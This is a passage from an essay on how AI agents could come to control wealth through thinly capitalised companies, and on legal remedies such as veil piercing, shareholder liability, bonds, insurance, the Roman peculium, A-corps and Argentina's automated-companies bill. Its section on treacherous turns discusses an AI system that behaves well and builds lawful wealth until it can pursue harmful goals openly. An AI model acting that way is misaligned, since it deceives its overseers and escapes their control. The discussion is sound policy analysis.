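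The comparison also suggests that the worked example is too pessimistic about real companies. Plants polluted somewhat more when the threat of parent liability was removed, but most did not abandon precautions. They still had to comply with environmental regulations, and many subsidiaries had substantial assets. An agent's company might have no comparable regulations to follow and no substantial assets. Under the *Bestfoods* test, a parent that operated the agent itself could be liable, so it would have a reason to stay out of the agent's work, much as it does under *Walkovszky*.

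### Why some owners would still pay

A well-known bank would find it difficult to hide behind a company with $200,000. If its agent emptied customers' accounts, the bank could lose far more in business than it saved in damages. A firm that wants customers to trust its agent will also usually have to put its name on the agent, which can weaken the legal protection. In *Walkovszky*, the New York Court of Appeals contrasted Carlton's fleet with an earlier case in which a company called Terminal had put its name on taxis that belonged to other companies. Terminal also serviced and dispatched the taxis, and the courts held it liable for an accident even though it owned no shares in those companies.

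Reputation is a much weaker restraint on an unknown trading firm. Its agent can make money from strangers who never learn whom they dealt with, and the firm can use a new company after every accident. Banks, exchanges and computing suppliers may impose some discipline by refusing to deal with a company that has no track record or no guarantor. But they will protect themselves against their own expected losses, which rarely include the wholesaler's deleted records.

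Limited liability also doesn't protect people from claims about their own wrongdoing. The driver of Seon's taxi was a defendant too, because working for a company doesn't excuse a driver from liability for hitting someone. If a manager at the subsidiary ignored warnings and gave the agent permission to delete other companies' files, a victim could sue her for negligence. If she used the agent to commit fraud, she could go to prison. Shavell notes that the threat of prison may deter people whose assets are too small for damages to matter.

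This personal liability generally depends on fault. If the owner and managers were careful, the victim can sue only the subsidiary. A careful owner who keeps few assets in the subsidiary would therefore pay nothing under a negligence rule and could lose at most $200,000 under strict deployer liability, even if the agent caused $5 million of harm.

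## Ways to make owners, insurers and lenders pay

The distribution company's subsidiary has only $200,000 to lose, but it would need to have $3.75 million at stake before it was worth paying someone to review its agent's actions. The rest could come from the company's owners, from a bond or insurance policy arranged in advance, or from the lenders and payment firms that do business with it.

### Veil piercing

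Courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil, which means making owners pay a company's debts despite limited liability. The tests differ between American states, but a claimant usually has to show that the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, and used it to commit fraud or a similar injustice. Mixed bank accounts and missing records help to prove this. Having too little capital in the company also helps, but courts seldom accept that alone, as Walkovszky found when he sued the owner of the two-taxi companies.

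Judges have practical reasons for their caution. Most states set no minimum capital for an ordinary company, so a court has no figure to compare with what the owner put in. The right amount also depends on which bills the company should be able to pay. The subsidiary rents its model and computing power by the month, and $200,000 may be plenty for that, but it looks inadequate only when compared with the cost of a $5 million accident that had a 1% chance of happening.

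Ohio legislators have considered a special test for AI companies. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced in September 2025, would stop AI systems from marrying, owning property or serving as company directors. News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* quotes the bill's sponsor, Representative Thad Claggett, who wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

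Despite that aim, the bill's section on veil piercing protects owners by default. Parent companies, controlling entities and "key stakeholders" (a term the bill doesn't define) owe nothing through veil piercing unless the claimant proves one of three things:

- An AI-related company was "intentionally undercapitalized to evade financial responsibility for damages".
- A corporate structure served to misrepresent, obscure or deflect liability for harm caused by AI.
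- The owner directly controlled decisions about the AI while trying to shield itself behind layers of companies.

In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, an official summary for legislators, Strohacker (2025) also reads the section as a list of the only circumstances in which these owners can be liable.

Owners of companies with too little money can therefore be held liable under HB 469, but the claimant has to prove why there was too little. A memo from the distribution company comparing the $58,000 it earns from an unsupervised agent with the $29,600 it would earn from a supervised one would be excellent evidence. A parent company with a good lawyer would instead record that the business needed $200,000.

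The claimant might not need to pierce the veil. The bill makes the "owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any direct or indirect harm, and it defines an owner as anyone who controls or deploys an AI system or otherwise exercises authority over it. A parent that set the agent's spending limits could itself be an owner. This provision doesn't mention fault, but another treats inadequate supervision as possible negligence, which would add little if owners were already strictly liable. A parent that had no involvement with the agent could argue that it had exercised no authority, so the bill, like *Walkovszky*, gives parent companies a reason to stay out of the agent's work.

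Legislators probably won't pass the bill by their mid-December 2026 deadline. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* lists three committee hearings, the last on 13 November 2025. A year later Claggett, who also chairs the committee, said that none of its eight AI bills was ready for a vote, according to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*.

A similar bill in the Missouri Senate, SB 1012, is more favourable to claimants. When an AI system causes significant harm, courts "may pierce the corporate veil" if, for example, someone intentionally undercapitalised the company to avoid paying damages. The claimant still has to prove intent, but the provision lets judges hold owners liable rather than giving owners a defence. NetChoice's *Missouri SB 1012, AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act* (2026), testimony from a technology trade group, opposed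 the whole bill and called its liability regime "untenable".

### Unlimited liability for shareholders

A rule that made only parent companies liable for their subsidiaries' torts, regardless of intent, would be easy to avoid, as Hansmann and Kraakman explained in 1991 in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*. If the rule covered only wholly owned subsidiaries, a parent could escape it by selling 5% of the shares. If it covered every holding above half, the parent could keep 49% and still control the company, provided the other shares were widely scattered. Another proposal covered companies with up to 25 shareholders, and Hansmann and Kraakman predicted that it would produce many companies with 26. Bayern's scheme of paying 1,000 strangers to become members would avoid any threshold of this kind.

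They would therefore end limited liability for torts. Under their pro rata rule, each shareholder owes the same percentage of the unpaid damages as she owns of the company. In their example, a rich investor owns 5% of a hotel company and two poor hoteliers own the rest. If a fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay, the investor owes $10 million. Under joint and several liability, the usual rule for business partners, she could owe the whole $200 million.

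The distribution company owns its entire subsidiary, so after a $5 million accident it would owe the $4.8 million that the subsidiary couldn't pay. It would therefore have the same incentive as under full liability, when supervising the agent earned it $10,000 a year more than leaving the agent alone. The owner who divided $20 million among 100 companies would also gain nothing by doing so.

A pro rata rule works less well when some shareholders are poor. If the distribution company gave 40% of the subsidiary to someone without savings, it would owe only 60% of the $4.8 million, or $2.88 million. With the subsidiary's own $200,000, the amount at stake would be $3.08 million, too little to make review worthwhile. The company could try to keep most of the profits by lending to the subsidiary at high interest. Hansmann and Kraakman expect courts to treat such a loan as shares, as they already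 do in tax cases.

Shareholders might also try to avoid liability after an accident by selling their shares to someone too poor to pay. To prevent this, liability would fall on whoever held the shares when victims filed their claims or when the company's managers first knew that claims were highly likely, whichever came first. If the company dissolved earlier without a successor, its last shareholders would be liable. The rule would need some adjustment for a company managed by software. The agent's log might record a deletion months before any human read it, and a court would have to decide whether the log counted as the managers' knowledge.

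There is precedent for the idea. California made shareholders liable pro rata from 1849 to 1931, and its industry still grew. But Hansmann and Kraakman acknowledge that tort claims against shareholders seem to have been rare in that period. California's experience is therefore evidence that investors will tolerate the rule, but it provides little evidence about whether the rule prevents accidents.

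Hansmann and Kraakman's most serious worry was about "high rollers", people who put nearly everything they have into a dangerous company and would go bankrupt after an accident. They doubted that many industries could find enough of them. A chemical plant needs a lot of money and skilled management, and lenders are reluctant to finance specialised equipment with little resale value. A high roller would therefore have to be rich enough to build the plant but have few other assets.

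That reassurance is much weaker for AI agents. A company that runs one needs no physical plant, and the agent supplies much of the skill, so somebody with $20,000 and a subscription could start such a company. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that safety regulation could fill the gap in industries with standard equipment, such as oil tankers, which inspectors can find and examine. Inspectors would have a harder time finding an agent on a rented computer.

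Joseph Grundfest, another law professor, objected that investors whom courts couldn't reach would buy up the shares of dangerous companies. Some would live abroad, and others would own so little that collecting from them would cost more than it recovered. In *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability?*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) replied that federal law could put all the claims from one disaster before a single court and make shareholders pay the costs of collection. They found foreign shareholders the hardest problem, and tentatively proposed requiring that about 60% of the shareholders in risky industries be people or institutions that American courts could reach, but exempting companies that bought a lot of insurance.

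This answer assumes that courts can reach the company. A foreign company that deploys an agent over the internet may have no American shareholders or assets. Shareholder liability would be easier to enforce within the United States because Hansmann and Kraakman treat it as tort law, so Illinois could apply its rule to an accident in Illinois even if the company were incorporated in Delaware. Janet Cooper Alexander, also a law professor, argued that existing rules on jurisdiction would prevent a single state from doing this, but she accepted that Congress could.

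LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes a federal law that would make the people who control a company liable for its torts, whether or not they hold shares. He points out that victims could usually enforce this in one lawsuit, whereas Hansmann and Kraakman's pro rata rule might require thousands. This seems a real advantage for ordinary companies, but the proposal leaves a gap for companies run by AI agents, because it attaches liability to actual control and not to the capacity to control. An owner who could stop the agent but never does might escape liability, and a barrier to AI-held wealth most needs to reach that owner. The pro rata rule avoids this gap because shareholders pay however little they interfere.

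Neither proposal would help the supplier in the $90,000 contract for computing time, because both concern torts. Hansmann and Kraakman would keep limited liability for contracts, since suppliers and lenders can ask for a guarantee.

### Minimum assets and bonds

A government could instead require any company that deploys an agent to have a minimum amount of money. In the worked example, the minimum would have to be $3.75 million, nearly nineteen times what the subsidiary has.

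The company has to keep this $3.75 million somewhere the agent can't spend it, such as a deposit with a court or regulator. If the company only had to own the money, it could let the agent invest it, and a rule meant to restrain AI-held wealth would put more wealth under an agent's control. The company could also buy a bond, which is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay victims if the company doesn't.

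Texas provides the best evidence on such requirements. Small oil and gas producers there could pollute land and water, go bankrupt, and leave the state to pay. A 2001 law made producers buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, insurers set the price based on a producer's safety record and their view of its ability to pay for environmental damage. Companies that had relied on bankruptcy to limit their losses would be expected to change the most.

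Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the state's administrative records to compare how small and large producers responded. Small producers' environmental performance improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost output moved to larger companies with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, and Boomhower suggests it may have been doing more harm than good.

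This is good evidence that a financial requirement can change how companies with few assets behave without changing their legal liability. If agents followed the same pattern, however, many would move from companies with $200,000 to companies with $200 million. The agents would be safer and their victims better off, but agents might control nearly as much wealth as before.

The size of a producer's bond in Texas depends on how many wells it has, but the requirement didn't end the problem of abandoned wells. Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift* reports that 31 companies filed for bankruptcy in the state in one year of the pandemic, and that campaigners expected taxpayers to pay for plugging wells. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland’s Water Reserve* (2026), the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says of clean-up costs that come up late in a case, "If the money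 is gone, the money is gone." Executives can also move money between companies during a bankruptcy. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry’s Slow Death* reports that as a company called Remnant went bankrupt, its leaders shifted assets and liabilities between companies they managed. Remnant left 401 wells in New Mexico, many of them idle.

Requiring a deposit for each agent would restrict an owner more than requiring one for each company, but agents are harder for a regulator to count than wells. If every company had to deposit $3.75 million, the owner with $20 million and 100 agents could put all of them in one company and leave them $16.25 million to manage. If the law required that deposit for every agent, he could afford only five agents, and they would have $1.25 million to manage after $18.75 million in deposits. But an agent can make seventeen copies of itself in a moment,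 and it isn't obvious whether the company then has one agent or eighteen.

The right amount would also vary widely between agents. An agent that books restaurant tables doesn't need a $3.75 million deposit, while one with access to thousands of companies' computers may need far more. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that regulators rarely know enough to set the right amount, so a fixed minimum tends to suit the smallest and safest companies in an industry, as with the $10,000 of insurance on each New York taxi.

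Hansmann and Kraakman think minimum asset requirements work better alongside wider liability. In the 1970s many small, thinly funded companies disposed of America's hazardous waste. A 1976 law required them to hold minimum assets or insurance, and the 1980 Superfund law spread liability to parent companies, lenders and customers in some circumstances. The industry then consolidated into fewer, larger and better-funded companies. Hansmann and Kraakman rely on an unpublished study for this, but they also mention a scholar who believed the wider liability had made companies smaller.

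### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance needs much less cash than a deposit. If the subsidiary had to buy full cover, and hiring the reviewer cut the premium from $50,000 to $10,000, it would supervise the agent to get the lower premium. The threat of a judgment isn't enough to make it do that, because it has only $200,000 to lose.

A low minimum would achieve much less. With $1 million of cover, supervision would save only $8,000 in premiums and $1,600 in expected payments from the subsidiary's own assets. The total saving would match the reviewer's salary only once cover reached $3.55 million.

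A flat premium gives the company no reason to pay for a reviewer, so the insurer also has to be able to tell whether anyone supervises the agent. Some supervision is easy to verify. For example, the insurer could require that the company's bank hold large transfers until a named employee approves them. It is harder to tell whether she reads what she approves, and an insurer that gave discounts for approvals would soon be giving them for 72-second approvals. The insurer could check by slipping a few obviously bad proposals into her queue and seeing how many she rejects.

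An insurer cares about the size of its claims, not who makes the company's decisions. It would give a large discount for the $5,000 software filter too, so accurate pricing would often encourage better software while leaving the agent in charge of the money.

Insurers will find it difficult to set premiums. Weil and colleagues, who favour compulsory cover for some uses of AI, distinguish accidents caused by a system's lack of capability from those caused by a capable system pursuing the wrong goal. They expect the first kind to become rarer as AI improves, but the second may become more frequent and more severe. Premiums based on past claims could then overstate the risk of the first kind and understate the risk of the second.

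Insurers may also refuse to sell the cover. If ordinary business policies exclude harm by AI agents and separate policies are scarce, a duty to insure becomes a ban for anyone who can't find a policy. Some supporters of the barrier would accept that, but it would let a few insurers decide which agents may operate. Those insurers would be most cautious about agents without a track record, which are not necessarily the ones with the most money.

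Making directors personally liable if they fail to buy enough insurance wouldn't solve these problems. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that where insurance is unavailable, sensible managers may resign, and a manager with few assets may accept the risk for a very high salary. HB 469 would require the directors of an agent's company to be human, but the company could spend less by appointing people with no savings who leave every decision to the agent.

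### Lenders, platforms and payment firms

Some scholars would let accident victims collect before lenders that hold security over a company's assets. If the subsidiary had borrowed $150,000 from such a lender, its victims would share $200,000 under this rule, instead of the $50,000 left after repaying the lender.

Hansmann and Kraakman think this might work better than shareholder liability for many companies with few owners, because a bank would start to check its borrowers' insurance. The effect on the subsidiary would be small. The lender would face a 1% annual chance of losing $150,000, an expected loss of $1,500 a year. It could cover this by charging one percentage point more interest, so it wouldn't insist on a $30,000 reviewer.

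The law could go further and make the lender liable for all the damages the company can't pay. The lender would then act as an insurer and have a strong reason to care about supervision. Courts applied a version of this rule to some lenders under the Superfund law. Hansmann and Kraakman object that it puts no upper limit on the lender's liability and makes credit scarce for companies whose lenders are badly placed to bear the risk. The rule also misses companies that don't borrow, and an agent that grows by reinvesting its profits may never need to.

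But nearly every agent that handles ordinary money needs a bank or payment firm, and most need a company to rent them computers. These firms are gatekeepers, meaning they can prevent harm by refusing service. Hansmann and Kraakman give a related example, in which a chemical manufacturer is liable for spills by the poorly funded trucking company it hires.

A gatekeeper rule for agents could be fairly narrow. A payment firm would be liable for an agent's harm only if it could not name a deployer with the required assets or insurance. Suppose the firm earns 0.5% on $1 million of payments that an unidentified agent makes in a year. It would collect $5,000 and, if the agent were as risky as the distribution company's older one, take on $50,000 of expected liability. The firm would either close the account or ask who deployed the agent. Its liability would end once it could name a deployer who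 met the requirement, so it would not need to examine every payment.

Arbel and colleagues propose AI-run companies whose human owners would be responsible only for harm they could reasonably have averted. Even if a payment firm identified such an owner, the owner might owe nothing.

Under gatekeeper liability, a payment firm might turn away harmless businesses with unusual paperwork, because it gains very little from a small customer and could lose millions. The rule would be unpopular with people who lost their accounts. Agents with their own Bitcoin keys could avoid payment firms entirely, and some foreign firms would accept customers that others refused. Lawmakers could extend the rule to cloud companies and to exchanges that convert Bitcoin into dollars. An anonymous agent would then have fewer places to spend its coins, but it could still hold them.

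### Losses too large for anyone to pay

An agent might cause a disaster that no deployer or insurer could pay for. Weil and colleagues mention damages of hundreds of billions of dollars, for example if an AI system that controls critical infrastructure fails.

Gabriel Weil suggested in 2024 that courts should award punitive damages after near misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The company would then pay for the risk it took as well as the harm it caused. Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the same weakness has a 1% annual chance of causing a near miss, a court could add $10 million to the damages for each near miss. The company would then expect to pay $100,000 a year for the disaster risk while it was still solvent.

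A court would have to estimate the probability of something that didn't happen, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Weil aimed the idea mainly at developers of advanced models, which seems right because a large developer can pay $10 million and fix the weakness in every copy of the model. The $200,000 subsidiary would go bankrupt even without the added damages. Weil and colleagues expect insurers to take on some near-miss liability, which would help when defendants can't pay, but several American states don't allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

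In October 2026, speakers at the panel Keith reported on discussed another model, the Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for American nuclear accidents. Each reactor operator buys a fixed amount of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute, up to a limit for each reactor. The law also caps the industry's total liability, and Congress decides how to handle any harm above the cap.

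If 1,000 deployers joined a similar pool, an accident whose damages exceeded the responsible company's insurance coverage by $1 billion would cost each member $1 million. Victims would be much more likely to be paid. But the company that caused the accident would bear only a thousandth of the extra cost, so the pool would give it very little reason to supervise its agent. Members might monitor one another, as the owners of a few dozen nuclear plants can, but this would be much harder for 1,000 companies whose agents change every month.

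The speakers also warned that a shared weakness could make hundreds of the pool's members liable in the same week, just when they needed each other's contributions. A pool of model developers would be easier to run, because there are fewer of them and regulators know who they are, but it would not change how deployers delegate.

### Which remedies limit AI-held wealth

The table applies some of these remedies to the subsidiary and its older agent, assuming that insurers and bond issuers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

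| Remedy | Victims receive after a $5 million loss | Net gain unsupervised | Net gain supervised | Subsidiary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 | $58,000 | $29,600 | Unsupervised agent |
| $1 million bond | $1.2 million | $48,000 | $27,600 | Unsupervised agent |
| Pro rata liability for a solvent parent | $5 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | Supervised agent |
| Full insurance, premium depends on supervision | $5 million | $10,000 | $20,000 | Supervised agent |
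| Full insurance, flat $50,000 premium | $5 million | $10,000 | −$20,000 | Unsupervised agent |

A small bond and a flat premium mainly compensate victims, as would a Price-Anderson pool. Shareholder liability and well-priced insurance also restore the incentive to prevent harm, which the subsidiary was designed to remove. Veil piercing would do the same if owners expected it, but they can too easily avoid it when the test requires proof of bad intent.

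Even the best of these remedies can only restore full liability, which does little about agents that seldom cause harm. If the trading firm had to buy a bond as large as its agent's fund, costing 1% a year, the fund's annual growth would slow from 30% to 29%, and after ten years the agent would have about $2.55 million instead of $2.76 million.

Two of the remedies could limit AI-held wealth even when agents do no harm. Gatekeeper liability would make it hard for agents without a known deployer to use banks, though identified deployers could still entrust their agents with as much as they liked. A cash deposit that rose with the agent's fund would have a broader effect. A firm that had to deposit a dollar for every dollar its agent controlled could give the agent at most half of the money it set aside for the purpose. To enforce this, a regulator would have to measure how much each agent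 controls, as it would for a levy.

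## Giving the agent its own fund as a limit on the owner's liability

Under strict liability, the distribution company keeps $20,000 a year if it supervises its older agent in its own name, and $58,000 if it puts the unsupervised agent in a separate company with $200,000. The separate fund is therefore worth $38,000 a year to it. Under negligence the fund is worth only $28,000, because the company earns $30,000 with a supervised agent in its own name.

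Suppose the separate company costs $33,000 a year to run, mostly because suppliers offer it worse terms. Under negligence, the distribution company would rather supervise its agent than pay this. Under strict liability it would pay, and the agent would control $200,000 that nobody reviews, so the stricter rule would increase AI-held wealth. This happens only within a range of costs. The distribution company would set up the separate company under either rule if it cost $1,000 a year to run, and under neither if it cost $40,000.

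Arbel and colleagues predict that people will find they can trust agents only so far, will refuse to give them unlimited access to bank accounts and digital wallets, and will look for a way to partition their assets.

### The Roman peculium

A Roman slave could not own property, but his master could let him manage a fund called the peculium, which might include cash, a workshop or even other slaves. The fund still belonged to the master, just as the $200,000 still belongs to the trading firm. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) cites the peculium as an early way of holding someone liable for the dealings of an actor that was not a legal person. The amount the master owed depended on what he had authorised, and creditors had a different type of lawsuit for each situation.

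| Action | When a creditor could use it | What the master owed | A similar case for the trading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Quod iussu* | The master had ordered the deal | The full debt | The firm tells its agent to sign the $90,000 contract |
| *Institoria* | The master had appointed the slave to manage a business, and the deal was part of that business | The full debt | The firm names the agent as its buyer |
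| *Exercitoria* | The master ran a ship and had appointed the slave as captain, and the deal was for the ship | The full debt | The firm puts the agent in charge of a distant venture |
| *De peculio* | The slave had a fund, and the master had neither ordered the deal nor appointed him to make it | No more than the fund was worth | The firm gives the agent $20,000 and leaves it to trade |

The jurist Ulpian justified the rule for ships by the needs of trade, since people often had to deal with a captain without knowing who he was. But according to another jurist, Africanus, someone who lent a captain money for repairs had to make sure that the ship needed them, and could not recover far more than they cost. A shop owner could also forbid dealings with his manager by posting a notice, if it was in plain view and in a language local customers could read. These rules resemble the compromise in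 which a deployer is liable unless it has published a limit that suppliers could easily check.

If a master dishonestly withdrew money from the fund, a Roman court still counted it as part of the fund, although it let him deduct what the slave owed him. If the slave had borrowed money and spent it for the master's benefit, the lender could recover that money from the master even when the fund was empty.

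These limits applied to contracts and debts. If a slave injured someone or damaged property, the master could usually choose between paying damages and handing the slave over to the victim. This capped the master's loss at the slave's value. Handing over a copy of the agent that deleted the wholesaler's customer records would not compensate the wholesaler, because the copy has almost no value.

### How slaves accumulated wealth

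Some slaves controlled a great deal of property. An inscription from the reign of Tiberius commemorates Musicus Scurranus, a slave of the emperor who worked for the treasury in Gaul. He had sixteen slaves of his own with him when he died in Rome, including a doctor and two cooks. He was exceptional. Slaves in mines and on large farms probably had little or nothing, and they rarely left inscriptions.

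Other slaves saved enough to buy their freedom, though the money they paid their masters with already legally belonged to the masters. Hopkins (1978), in *Conquerors and Slaves*, explains that masters agreed because the payment could buy a younger replacement. Dari-Mattiacci (2013), in *Slavery and Information*, argues that when a master could not easily tell how well a slave was working, rewards were more useful than punishment, and the prospect of freedom was a powerful reward.

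*Depersonalization of Business in Ancient Rome* (Abatino, Dari-Mattiacci and Perotti, 2011) compares a business run by a slave with a peculium to a modern company, because its owners could invest, leave the management to the slave and risk little more than that fund. A master who gave orders could owe the full debt, so he had the same reason to stay out of the business as a shareholder has after *Walkovszky*.

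Roman history is therefore good evidence that a legal system can limit an owner's liability to a fund that someone else manages, but weaker evidence that the limit makes funds grow. Slaves were human beings, and many accumulated money because they wanted to be free. The trading firm doesn't have to promise its agent anything, so it can cap its losses and still take the profits every year. It can also copy a successful agent and give each copy a fund, whereas a Roman master had to find and train another person.

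### Electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a legal status for robots. In the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they caused. In the same resolution, Parliament suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, with limited liability for manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who contributed to the fund.

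More than 150 specialists in robotics, law and other fields opposed electronic personhood in a 2018 open letter. One of them, the law professor Nathalie Nevejans, argued that it would remove manufacturers' responsibility. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant likewise warned in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that people could use artificial legal persons as shields against liability.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on who else remains liable. Suppose a robot with a fund of €100,000 causes €1 million of damage. If the victim can also sue the manufacturer and the owner, the fund gives her one more source of payment. If the robot's liability replaces theirs, she cannot recover the remaining €900,000. The Parliament had not chosen between these arrangements, but its suggestion of limited liability for contributors gave critics good reason to fear the second. In October 2020 the Parliament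 adopted a resolution on AI liability that rejected legal personality for AI systems.

### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues would give legal personality to a company instead of to the software. Their proposed algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, would own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. AI systems would run it and identified humans would own it. A change of owner would take effect only after it appeared in a public record.

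A public registry would also hold each A-corp's cryptographic keys and its agents' spending limits, so a supplier's software could reject a $90,000 order from an agent with a $10,000 limit. In return, the A-corp would be bound by a properly signed order even if the agent had disobeyed instructions. Arbel and colleagues think the law should eventually require A-corps for AI systems that deal with the public, perhaps with joint liability for businesses that don't check an agent's credentials.

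By default, the owners would lose no more than their stake, unless a court pierced the veil or they were at fault themselves. Arbel and colleagues' main arguments for this limit are that it would encourage people to use A-corps instead of anonymous agents, and that making the owner pay deters nothing when no human could practicably have prevented the harm.

The second reason does not account for how much owners use their agents. In the earlier example with a 1.5% risk and a $55,000 reviewer, full liability led the distribution company to stop using its agent. An owner who cannot make an agent safer can still give it less money or switch it off. For someone who wants to limit AI-held wealth, those decisions matter more than precautions. Arbel and colleagues say they are not dogmatic about limited liability and would consider making owners fully liable if experience justified it.

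Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, instead proposes that AI systems run operating companies with defined purposes, while a holding company under human control bears ultimate liability. A test using limited companies in the EU is in development. If the holding company had $20 million, victims would be much better protected than under the A-corp default. But if it also had limited liability and few assets, the humans behind it would be as shielded from liability as the owner of the $200,000 subsidiary.

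### Using the agent's assets to control it

Arbel and colleagues have a more ambitious reason for giving AI systems property. They imagine a legal system in which only Wal-Mart could be liable for an employee's murderous rampage. Wal-Mart should pay if a manager ordered the killing or could easily have prevented it. But the company often can't know what an employee is planning, whereas the employee knows and can choose not to do it. They argue that an AI agent is in a similar position to the employee, because its owner can't predict or check everything it does.

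A court can take an A-corp's money, even though it can't imprison software. An agent needs computing power, and usually other resources, to pursue any goal, so losing its assets limits what it can do. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. The thesis requires only that the agent recognise that paying damages would interfere with its goal, not that it be conscious or fear punishment.

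They expect the same pressure to keep order inside the company. An AI manager that let a careless agent spend money would risk the whole fund, so it would grant narrow permissions and watch how its agents used them. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money and disappear.

The comparison with Wal-Mart is imperfect because an employee already has a body, a reputation and perhaps some savings that the law can threaten, while an AI agent has to control wealth before a court can threaten to take it away. In a passage that Brensing quotes, Hadfield and Koh accept that agents could answer in court themselves only if they had assets "under their 'control'" that a court could seize.

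The assets would also have to be large. Suppose the distribution company's older agent runs an A-corp with $200,000 and cares only about keeping that money. The $5,000 software filter, which cuts the annual risk of a $5 million loss from 1% to 0.3%, would reduce its expected payments by $1,400 a year. The agent would buy the filter only if it had more than about $714,000 to lose, and would pay $30,000 for a human reviewer only if it had more than $3.75 million to lose, the same figure as for a human owner.

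An agent that also valued its future earnings would have more to lose. If it expected to keep $60,000 a year for ten years, bankruptcy would cost it $800,000 in all, enough to make the filter worthwhile. But this works only if the human owner leaves the profits in the company. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who disagrees with an agent's goals might take all the assets as dividends and close the A-corp. They suggest that owners of successful A-corps might instead pay their agents a kind of salary, by letting the agents use some of the assets for their own purposes. That would strengthen the incentive by giving AI systems wealth that no human directed, even in principle.

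There is also little evidence that agents respond to legal penalties as the theory requires. In an online simulation by Arbel and colleagues, language models change their choices as the penalties change, but this does not show that they would do so after months of managing real money.

### Treacherous turns and AI oligarchy

A treacherous turn occurs when an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to pursue harmful goals openly. An A-corp might help such a system by giving it money it could not otherwise obtain. Arbel and colleagues reply that a system with harmful goals would seek resources anyway, and that it is better if the system holds them where a court can find and confiscate them. The chance to earn money lawfully would also make breaking the law less attractive. If thousands of A-corps benefited from trade, they would have reason to oppose any A-corp that threatened it,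 and their methods for monitoring their own agents could help humans monitor A-corps.

These replies are more convincing for ordinary fraud than for a treacherous turn. A system waiting for its chance would obey the law as long as a court could take its assets. Its record would be excellent, and its fund might be growing at 30% a year. Other A-corps might not oppose it, because many could run on the same model and share its goals.

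LoPucki would bar algorithms from running companies, while Arbel and colleagues would tax A-corps that came to control much of the economy. They say taxes may discourage AI systems less than they discourage people, because software may not value leisure. Voters could also keep A-corps out of critical sectors or let them grow only after they have built a record of trustworthy behaviour.

The last idea would limit AI-held wealth more directly than liability does, because it applies even to companies that have harmed nobody. But it depends on governments staying willing to enforce it against businesses that might by then provide a large share of their tax revenue. And a system planning a treacherous turn could easily earn a good record.

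### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government has proposed a simpler version of such a company. It sent the bill to Congress on 29 May 2026, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib. MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* reports that Article 14 defines an automated company as one that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operations.

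The company would have to pay from its own assets for harm its algorithms or agents cause. That clause doesn't mention carelessness, so a court could read it as strict liability. But the liability would be limited to those assets, according to elDiarioAR's *El Gobierno oficializa la reforma societaria*. So in Argentina too, the distribution company's subsidiary could lose no more than its $200,000.

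An official told elDiarioAR that somebody could develop an algorithm that writes news articles, and newspapers could then hire the algorithm's company. He said the government wanted new AI businesses to choose Argentina. El Cronista's *Reforma clave* reports that the government's model was Ireland, which attracted foreign companies with favourable legal and tax rules. This resembles the competition for company charters that LoPucki predicted.

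President Javier Milei defended the bill in the Financial Times. Days later the historian Yuval Noah Harari attacked it, warning that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. In their account of the exchange, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib support Milei's general idea but criticise his bill. It would require an automated company to declare its automation in its charter and include "Automatizada" in its name, which they say would label the company without restraining it. They add that the bill leaves out cryptographic keys and the disclosure of owners, so victims may be unable to find the company they need to sue. El Cronista reports that the bill would give every company a public digital file, but this would be little help to a victim who doesn't know which company's agent caused the harm.

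Registration and disclosure, which Arbel, Goldstein and Salib think would answer Harari's warning, would answer only part of it. Victims could find a defendant, and courts could find its money. But a registered company can become as rich as an anonymous one, so registration does little to limit the influence that AI systems could gain by lawfully controlling a large share of the economy.

Federico Sturzenegger, the minister behind the bill, told senators in June that there was no reason to think automated companies would be less safe (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The bill then stalled until 11 August, when its supporters revived the committee debate (Ybarra, 2026, *Senado*).

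Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text would even have let AI agents replace humans on boards of directors, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced changes that would require automated companies to have responsible humans. If "responsible" meant paying damages that the company couldn't, these people would have a strong reason to supervise its agents, but if it only meant receiving court papers, the owner's losses would still be limited to the fund.

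The bill had apparently not become law by December 2026. The Senate held its last ordinary session of the year in late November and voted on electoral reform and gambling, among other subjects (Infobae, *Además de las leyes de Ludopatía I y II*, 2026). The ordinary period closed on 30 November. The executive sets the agenda for any extraordinary sessions (Perfil, *Vandalismo rural y bullying*), so the government could still bring the bill back before the next ordinary period.

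### Whether the fund shrinks or grows

A separate fund gives the trading firm a new reason to withdraw profits, because money it has lawfully withdrawn is normally safe from claims.

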